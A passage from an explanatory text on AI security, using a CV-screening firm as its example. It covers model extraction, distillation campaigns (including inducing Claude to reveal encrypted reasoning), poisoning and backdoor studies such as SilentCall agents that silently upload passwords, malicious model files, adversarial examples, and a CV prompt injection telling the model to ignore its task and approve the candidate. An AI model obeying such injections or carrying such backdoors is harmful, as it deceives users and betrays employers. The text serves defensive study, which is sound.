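| Token | Row of *W* | Scores for prompt A, *h* = (1, 2) | Scores for prompt B, *h* = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt C, *h* = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
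| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| never | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The attacker, who sees only the scores, can't predict prompt B's scores from prompt A's, but can see that every score for prompt C is double A's score, minus B's. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because every hidden vector with two numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The table of scores therefore has rank 2 however many prompts the attacker adds, and from the rank the attacker learns the model's width *d*.

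The attacker can also write the scores for A and B side by side as a matrix with four rows and two columns, and use it as the last layer. This layer produces A's scores from the hidden vector (1, 0) and B's from (0, 1). It equals *W* multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, so the attacker has recovered *W* "up to a linear transformation". Further queries would not reveal the unknown matrix, because multiplying *W* by any invertible matrix *G* and *h* by the inverse of *G* leaves every score unchanged.

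Real scores contain rounding errors, so their rank can't be computed exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and looked for where the contributions suddenly drop. On five of six open models, they found the width to within one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

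No commercial service that the attackers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. A token's log probability is its score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that response. Customers could also raise the scores of chosen tokens with a feature called logit bias. The attackers raised four tokens' scores enough to bring them into the top five beside the usual top token. They subtracted the usual top token's log probability and the known boost from each of the four log probabilities, which left the difference between each token's original score and the top token's. They repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary to obtain a complete column of the table. Finding the width takes fewer queries than copying the layer because it needs scores for only slightly more than *d* tokens.

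| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, to protect the weights, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of either GPT-3.5 model. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack. After the researchers disclosed the attack, both companies changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive.

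The researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer and no immediate practical use for that layer. The attack depended on two features that each had legitimate uses, so a network engineer reviewing OpenAI's servers would have had no reason to object to either. Another research group independently found the same weakness at about the same time.

### Imitating a model by distillation

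A thief who wants a useful product doesn't need the original weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a stolen model's fidelity from its accuracy. A model with high fidelity gives nearly the same output as the original on every input. Accuracy only requires it to perform as well as the original on the tasks the thief cares about, which is much easier to achieve.

The usual method is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Most developers do this legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how competitors do it without permission. They write prompts that cover a valuable skill, such as coding with tools, submit them in huge numbers and train on the responses. They may also have the teacher write practice tasks or grade the student's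 work. One typical prompt asks for expert data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning. It looks harmless on its own, but it signals an attack when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially valuable as training material. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives figures from Anthropic's own tests. A student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

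Anthropic therefore gives the reasoning only in encrypted form to customers, who send it back with their next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot got around this by saving the encrypted reasoning, opening a new session and inducing Claude to write it out in plain text. Moonshot didn't have to break the encryption, because Claude has to be able to read its own reasoning and could be induced to repeat it.

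### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of harvesting their models' outputs in coordinated campaigns, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts. Anthropic published the most detailed figures, counting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February, and much larger campaigns in September.

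| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | None reported | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
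| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The totals cover periods too different in length to rank the companies by. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but it averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with Alibaba's 1.6 million. In June, Anthropic had also reported 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, some of which are included in the later count.

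An exchange isn't necessarily a training example either. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also found that Moonshot sent Claude some of its own customers' requests, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, presented the answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of them for training. The customers apparently didn't know that a US company was receiving their data. One of them, probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a single person. Another, an engineer at a state-owned company, revealed working passwords.

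Anthropic attributes the campaigns to named companies based on internet addresses, payment methods and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The US government has since backed the general accusation. In a joint September advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and describe distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

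Part of the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled other models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the source models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the dates are wrong.

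The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the advisory's claims as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

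The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the US companies agree. But US companies that distil China's open models use weights that the developers published for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The spokesperson did not address the fake accounts or stolen credit cards, which would be fraud regardless of how the buyer used the answers.

The US government had mostly gone no further than the advisory. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that as of October it had not put any of the companies on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to the organisations named on it. The executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation either. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was a bill before Congress, and on 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case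 for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

### What a distilled copy reproduces

A distilled student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and structure, so it is a less exact copy than a stolen file. It learns how the teacher handles the tasks in the harvested exchanges, and often more. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation from a frontier model can help a student achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student picking up general reasoning ability, which helps with nearly everything.

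Anthropic also says that the safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the student model. This is easy to believe of the filters that check requests and answers, because they are separate programs that the distiller never receives. The student could learn refusals from the teacher's answers, but the distiller chooses which answers to train on and has no reason to include many refusals. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but the company has a commercial interest in it and also uses it to support export controls on chips.

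The CV firm's main loss would be commercial. A rival could imitate its model without paying recruiters to grade old CVs, and the imitation would rank most applicants roughly as the original does, including any the original ranks unfairly.

### Learning about the training data

Queries can also reveal facts about a model's training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether it was in that data. Showing that a particular CV was in the CV firm's data, for instance, would reveal that its owner had once applied for a job through one of the recruiters. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text from their training data than to similar text that wasn't in it. The attacker can test for this by training comparison models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles.

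In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a model's training data from its outputs. An early demonstration recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by searching for the image that the model most confidently matched to a name.

Membership inference is difficult against large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion weights. The attack worked better than chance, but in practical settings, when given one text from the training data and one from outside it, it would pick the training text less than 70% of the time. The CV firm's model may be more exposed, because fine-tuning often repeats a small set of documents, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. By comparison, a model sees most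 web pages only once or a few times among billions.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

Only a party that controls access to the model can limit what users learn by querying it. If the firm runs the model itself, the firm has that control. If it buys access to a commercial model, the seller mainly has it, along with any cloud platform that resells the access. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over downloaded copies.

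**Rate limits** are the simplest defence, but large attacks evade them by spreading requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A limit low enough to stop such an attack would also block many ordinary businesses. The CV firm would also struggle to tell a rival from an employer with 5,000 applicants in the week that applications close. Carlini and colleagues add that to catch an attacker with many accounts, a service has to combine all its users' records, which creates a privacy risk.

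**Coarser outputs** give the attacker less to learn from. The CV firm could return three bands instead of exact scores, but employers would no longer see which of two candidates in the same band scored higher. The seller of a language model could remove logit bias, which some customers use to keep answers in a fixed format. A milder step would be to forbid customers to combine it with log probabilities, because the 2024 attack cost about a tenth as much with both. Hiding the log probabilities entirely would not have been enough, because the researchers could still recover the scores from logit bias alone with more queries. Tool maintainers can also help by making their serving software omit such details unless an operator asks for them.

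Claude now summarises its reasoning for the same purpose. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction on the newest models. All customers who use Anthropic's programming interface are now prevented from editing the earlier part of a conversation and sending it back with Claude's encrypted reasoning attached, because distillers had used such edits to extract the reasoning. Honest developers also made these edits, for example to shorten a long conversation, and now have to change their software or let the service drop the reasoning, which can use many more tokens.

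NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why. In June 2026, three months before the agencies gave this advice, Anthropic apologised for using invisible safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an online commentary, points out that Anthropic told users when it passed a suspected distillation request to a weaker model, but left a separate set of safeguards against AI development work out of its launch post. As the software developer Willison (2026) quotes it, Anthropic had chosen invisible safeguards because users can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to get right, and it now considered this "the wrong tradeoff".

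**Account checks** are the responsibility of whoever signs up the customer, so a model seller also depends on the cloud platforms that resell its model. Anthropic bans accounts that it links to a campaign and can require users to prove their identity if it suspects them of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country. Honest users lose some privacy and face some delay as a result. Ordinary account security also matters, because some of the distillers used keys stolen from legitimate customers.

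**Watermarks** are faint statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the pattern, which helps the owner prove the copying but doesn't prevent it. Whoever runs the model can add a watermark, though rewriting the text can weaken it. The watermark also slightly constrains the wording of all the model's output, including text for honest customers.

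Combined, these measures can make a large difference. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that Anthropic's new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though the estimate can hardly include campaigns that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The filter that blocks attempts to extract reasoning also stops some legitimate requests. The rate is below one in a thousand, but a business that sends 10,000 requests a day could still lose several, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying customers.

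A developer with weaker defences keeps that revenue and may gain the customers that a stricter one rejects. Zhipu first tried to distil the cyber skills of Fable, which was Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

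## Data poisoning and model poisoning

Someone who controls what the CV firm's model learns from can change its behaviour, possibly without touching any of the firm's machines, whereas a rival who queries the model learns from it but doesn't change it. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against two such attacks, among others. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* describes data poisoning as trying to manipulate "the training data set" and model poisoning as trying to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training".

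In the example, the training data set is the old CVs with the recruiters' grades, and the pre-trained component is the open-weight model. One act can fall under both headings. If a stranger plants text on the web and the model developer trains on it, the developer has suffered data poisoning, and a firm that downloads the resulting model has arguably suffered model poisoning.

### How a backdoor works

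Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary testing will usually catch that. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date. An attacker plants one roughly like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger and a behaviour, and writes examples in which the behaviour follows the trigger.
2. The examples get into the training data, where they sit among a much larger number of ordinary ones.
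3. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights again and again to make each example's continuation more likely. The trigger is the best available predictor of the strange behaviour, so these adjustments link the two.
4. The ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, so the model learns to behave normally without it.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker supplies the trigger, or waits for a user to supply it by accident.

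Test scores stay normal because the test questions don't contain the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared a backdoored model of 6.9 billion weights with the clean original on eight standard benchmarks. No score differed by more than one percentage point.

The ordinary examples in step 4 can hide the backdoor and also make it work on kinds of input that were never poisoned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small program to recognise handwritten digits. They added a white patch to the corner of some pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. With 500 poisoned pictures, the program mistook a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added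 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. The program still almost never mistook unpatched digits for a 7.

They explain that every 0 to 4 in the first set had a patch, so the program could link the wrong label to either the digit's shape or the patch. The clean pictures ruled out the shape.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by the share of training data it needed, which made large models look fairly safe. Poisoning 0.1% of 260 billion tokens takes 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

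The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

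The poisoned documents were designed to make models produce gibberish when they encountered a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a raw model, whereas they could test for something like insecure code only after further training. An attacker might still use it, for instance by putting the trigger on a website to make models useless whenever they read that site.

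The researchers measured success by giving each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens are, so it is high for random text. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. At every model size, the rise was over 200 with 250 documents, and the attack failed with 100.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The shares follow from dividing that by the size of each training set:

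| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share poisoned by 250 documents | Approximate rise in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% (1 token in 29,000) | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% (1 in 95,000) | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% (1 in 333,000) | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% (1 in 619,000) | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no more resistant to poisoning. If anything, the smallest model was the most resistant.

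Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that were followed by three mock-Latin words. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to the CV firm, since fine-tuning is the only training it does.

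The figure of 250 documents applies to backdoors that make a model output gibberish, tested in models much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a smaller test with fine-tuning alone, the backdoors from pretraining didn't survive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic adds that the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would end up in the training data could simply make the page longer.

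### Harmful behaviour takes more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned each into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and kept the post-training clean. This planted a harmful backdoor, which made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

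One trigger was a string of ten rare characters that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of the targeted company might type in an ordinary request. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the file path worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model. In single attempts it worked about half the time. The figure for the 0.6-billion-parameter model was 13.1%.

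A poisoning rate of 0.1% is about half a million documents here. With 250 documents, neither trigger ever worked in the finished agents. The results for the rare characters show how uneven the effect is in between:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
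| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The percentages are again the share of prompts on which the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts. In the middle column, ten times as much poison gave a weaker backdoor, and 50,000 documents worked far better on the middle model than on the largest. The 50,000-document figures come from single runs, and runs with identical settings differed a lot (from 0.3% to 9.4% for the 1.7-billion model at the highest dose). The smaller doses also went into training sets of different sizes. The table therefore doesn't establish whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour. It does show that an attacker who wants an agent to run malicious commands should expect to need far more than 250 documents.

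The wording of the documents also mattered. In most earlier research, attackers wrote fake conversations in which an assistant carries out the bad command. Hu and colleagues also tried ordinary technical prose, such as a note in a software project mentioning that a certain path now triggers a certain command. The prose reached 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the fake conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned way of responding more easily than learned information about how things work. Prose is also much harder to filter out because it looks like the rest of the web.

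Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes fewer examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a dishonest publisher trains a useful agent and releases it with a backdoor. The agents in the study worked normally until the system date reached 2026, then did the requested job but also uploaded the user's passwords and keys. The backdoor triggered on at least 99.6% of requests with that date. The agents' replies never mentioned the upload, although nobody had rewarded them for hiding it. The researchers had created the training data by adding the upload command to existing conversations without changing the replies, so the agents had only seen replies that didn't mention it.

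In 161 further training runs, the backdoor never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and usually succeeded with 1,000 or more. Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful only if it activated at least 90% of the time, so weaker ones may exist below 750. The share of poisoned examples didn't predict success, but when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models also misbehaved without the trigger, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

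### How poison gets into the training data

Developers don't train on the web as it stands. They extract the text from each page and discard most of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted by an attacker would get through. They took real pages from a public web archive, replaced existing comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the published filters of an open model:

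- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for length, language and quality.

Multiplied together, these give about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to attempt comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software. The true number may be higher because the researchers did not post on live sites, where spam protection would stop some comments.

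Attackers can also poison datasets that consist of links. They buy expired domains that the links point to and put new content there, so that later downloaders get something other than what the dataset's makers saw. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, an attacker could poison 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images, this way for about $60.

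### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can also do harm before it answers any requests. Developers have long saved PyTorch models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Loading the file with the ordinary pickle loader therefore runs any code its author put in it.

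This attack involves both model-level and infrastructure security, because it arrives as a model but results in a conventional break-in. The weights in the file may be fine. In February 2024, the security company JFrog described a model called baller423/goober2 that a user had uploaded to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. When someone loaded the model, it connected to an outside address and gave whoever was there a command line on the victim's computer.

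Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files for dangerous function calls, but this catches known patterns, and attackers can work around it. A year after JFrog's report, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that the site's scanner had not flagged. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and put the malicious code at the beginning, so it ran before the loading program reached a broken part of the file and stopped.

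A safer file format is a better remedy than scanning because it removes the file's ability to run code. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores only the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged. Some risk remains, because the programs that read these files can have bugs and some models come with separate Python scripts. PyTorch's option for loading pickle files more safely, with the bypass described earlier, is a compromise between scanning and switching formats.

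A backdoor in a model's weights survives conversion to Safetensors because the conversion preserves the weights. A scanner that looks for function calls will also miss it, because the backdoor contains none.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash works like the checksum in the file-copying example. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the firm can tell whether its copy matches the one the developer published. A signature also proves where the model came from. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Before release, access controls limit who can change the training data or the weights and record who changes them.

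These measures stop real attacks. If a dataset's makers publish a hash with every link, the expired-address trick fails because the new images won't match their hashes. Signatures also help with repackaged models. Volunteers often convert a new release into smaller, compressed versions, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever does the conversion could add a backdoor that would reach many users. The developer's signature won't match a converted file, so the firm can at least see that it is now trusting someone else.

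But a signature can't show that the training was clean. The dishonest publisher in *SilentCall* could sign the backdoored model, and the check would pass because the file is the one the publisher made. It would also pass for an honest developer who had unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages. Hashing the training data would show only that the developer trained on exactly the text it collected, including any poisoned comments already there. The common advice to load only trusted models is therefore sound for file security but much weaker for model behaviour, because even a trustworthy developer may not know that its model was poisoned.

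### Filtering, detection and retraining

Developers can defend against poisoning by cleaning the training data, but existing filters aren't designed to detect poison. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed almost 95% of the pages with poisoned comments. They also removed about 93% of the same pages with their original comments, so they were rejecting low-quality pages rather than detecting poison. Rewriting the training text with a language model, which some developers do to improve its quality, removed the gibberish type of poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Graf and colleagues propose using provenance instead, for example by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, but nobody seems to have measured how well that would work.

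A filter that looks for harmful content is unlikely to catch poisoned examples whose text is harmless. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on a few examples in which the assistant replies only with a word like "Sure" can make it carry out harmful requests later.

Clarke and colleagues went further, with examples that contained only lists of numbers. They told a model to answer everything in German, had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael, and trained a copy of the original model on the results. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect. The number-list version works only if the poisoner starts from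 the same model as the victim, which is easy when the model is public. An auditor who trained a test model on the suspicious lists alone would have concluded they were safe.

Detection in the finished model looks more promising, though the evidence is narrow. Pallakonda and colleagues tried four methods on their own backdoored agents:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each command before the agent runs it | Only the running agent | Caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
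| Asking ordinary questions with the model's randomness turned up | The weights, and a way to recognise the bad behaviour | Backdoored models misbehaved on 2–4% of prompts at the highest setting, and clean ones never did |
| Measuring how far the weights have moved from the original model's | The original model, and a clean one trained in the same way | Backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far |
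| Comparing scores on safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks, and a clean model trained in the same way | No reliable difference |

The malicious examples all used the same command in different conversations, so the perfect score in the first row is weak evidence about other attacks. The checker combined a small classifier, which was not trained on this command, with a larger model that judged the most suspicious cases in context. It added about half a second per command on average. The second method worked because randomness weakens the link between trigger and behaviour, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, which a real defender usually wouldn't.

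Retraining on clean data gives mixed results. When Souly and colleagues kept training their German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that instruction tuning removed most of it. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, tuning cut the shift in preferences from 19 percentage points to 2.6. In the smallest, a shift of 7.4 points remained. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived every stage of clean post-training almost unchanged, and it was strongest in the largest model. The type of behaviour may explain the difference, because ordinary training examples can easily change a general preference but rarely contain the particular trigger needed to train a backdoor away.

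The sure way to undo data poisoning is to remove the poisoned data and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. If the poisoned data was part of a large model's pretraining data, this may mean training from scratch.

### The CV firm's two problems

The firm can finish the infrastructure work for the downloaded model in an afternoon. It can get the weights in Safetensors format from the developer's own page, check the hash or signature, load them first on an isolated machine, and record the exact version in case someone later reports a backdoor in it. After that, the firm depends heavily on the developer, because only the developer can examine the original training text.

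The detection methods are less useful than they appear in the table. The best of them inspects an agent's commands, but a CV-screening model only produces scores, and a score inflated by a backdoor looks like any other. The firm can change one detail of a CV at a time, such as a university or a phrase in the personal statement, and see whether the score jumps, but this will find a trigger only if somebody happens to try it.

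The firm has more control over its fine-tuning data. An applicant who wrote one of the old CVs could have included an odd phrase, but a recruiter assigned the grade, so planting a backdoor takes a dishonest recruiter or a recruiter's stolen account. Logins and change records protect against the stolen account, but not against a recruiter with a valid login who gives top grades to every CV that mentions a certain training course. If five recruiters split 5,000 CVs about evenly, each graded about 1,000, which is roughly the number at which the *SilentCall* backdoor usually took hold. A bias towards certain CVs is also simpler for a model to learn than stealing passwords while doing another job, so it may well take fewer CVs.

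The firm should therefore store the recruiter's name with every grade. It can then fine-tune the model once on all the data and once without a single recruiter's grades, and compare how the two versions rank CVs like those the recruiter graded, where any trigger is most likely to appear. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that training on the suspect's grades alone, instead of leaving them out, could miss a backdoor that forms only in combination with other recruiters' grades. If the comparison points to a backdoor, the firm can delete the suspect's grades and fine-tune again from the original weights, which costs it far less than retraining would cost the developer.

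## Attacks through the input: adversarial examples and prompt injection

An attacker who can't influence a model's training can still choose the finished model's input. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act also covers one such attack, adversarial examples. A related attack, prompt injection, matters more to the CV firm because any applicant can try it.

### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change, chosen to raise the model's error as much as possible. The attacker limits the size of the change. For a photograph, the limit might be 3% lighter or darker per pixel, so that a person would still see the same picture. If *x* is the input, *y* the correct answer and *L* the model's error, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible while no part of δ exceeds the limit ε. Developers also use *L* in training, but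 they lower it by adjusting the weights.

A simple linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose a program multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight, adds up the results and accepts any input that scores above zero. The weights average 0.5 if we ignore their minus signs, and the attacker may change each feature by 0.01. The attacker adds 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.01 wherever it is negative, so every change pushes the score up:

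1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5

An input that scored −2 now scores 3, and the program accepts it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.16 if every weight is 0.5 or −0.5. A model can therefore perform well on noisy data and still be easy to fool on purpose. The problem grows with the number of features, since the same change to 10,000 of them would move the score by 50.

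For small changes to its input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how strongly each pixel affects the error and change the pixels as in the linear example, usually in several small steps. An attacker without the weights can work on a similar model instead, because a change that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. An imitation made by distillation would work well for this.

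Attacks on text need a different method because words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes automated searches that use a model's internals to find a string of characters that makes the model less likely to refuse a request. These strings are effective but unreadable. Other attackers have a second language model write and revise the prompts, which requires no access to the internals and produces normal-looking text. The CV firm is exposed to both methods. The model it fine-tuned has public weights, so an attacker could prepare an input on a private copy, although the firm's fine-tuning might make that input less effective.

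### What adversarial training gains and costs

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer generates adversarial examples against the current version of the model and trains it on them with the correct labels. The model learns to give the right answer even after the worst change to the input within a set limit.

Adversarial training helps a lot. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. A classifier without adversarial training gets nearly every attacked photograph wrong, even though it gets nearly every unaltered one right. The paper predicts that larger models and more data would slowly raise accuracy under attack to a ceiling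 of about 90%. People don't do much better, partly because some of the altered pictures no longer look like their original class.

Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training because the developer has to calculate new attacks throughout, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered pictures. It protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a classifier that resists faint changes across a whole picture may still misclassify one with a sticker in the corner.

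The CV firm's biggest difficulty is that an attacker isn't limited to small changes, because applicants can put anything in their CVs.

### Instructions hidden in a CV

Prompt injection exploits a language model's ability to follow instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and enters the instructions. For example, an employer might use the job-description box to ask for the firm's confidential prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in material that the system will process later.

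*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example very close to the CV firm's product. A recruitment system uses a model to check whether a CV meets the employer's requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that instructs the model to ignore this task and approve the candidate for interview. A recruiter who opens the PDF can't see the line, but the software that extracts the text passes it to the model with the rest of the CV.

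Infrastructure security does not detect the attack. The employer's login is valid, the encrypted connection carries the hidden line unchanged, and the file is a well-formed PDF with no malware.

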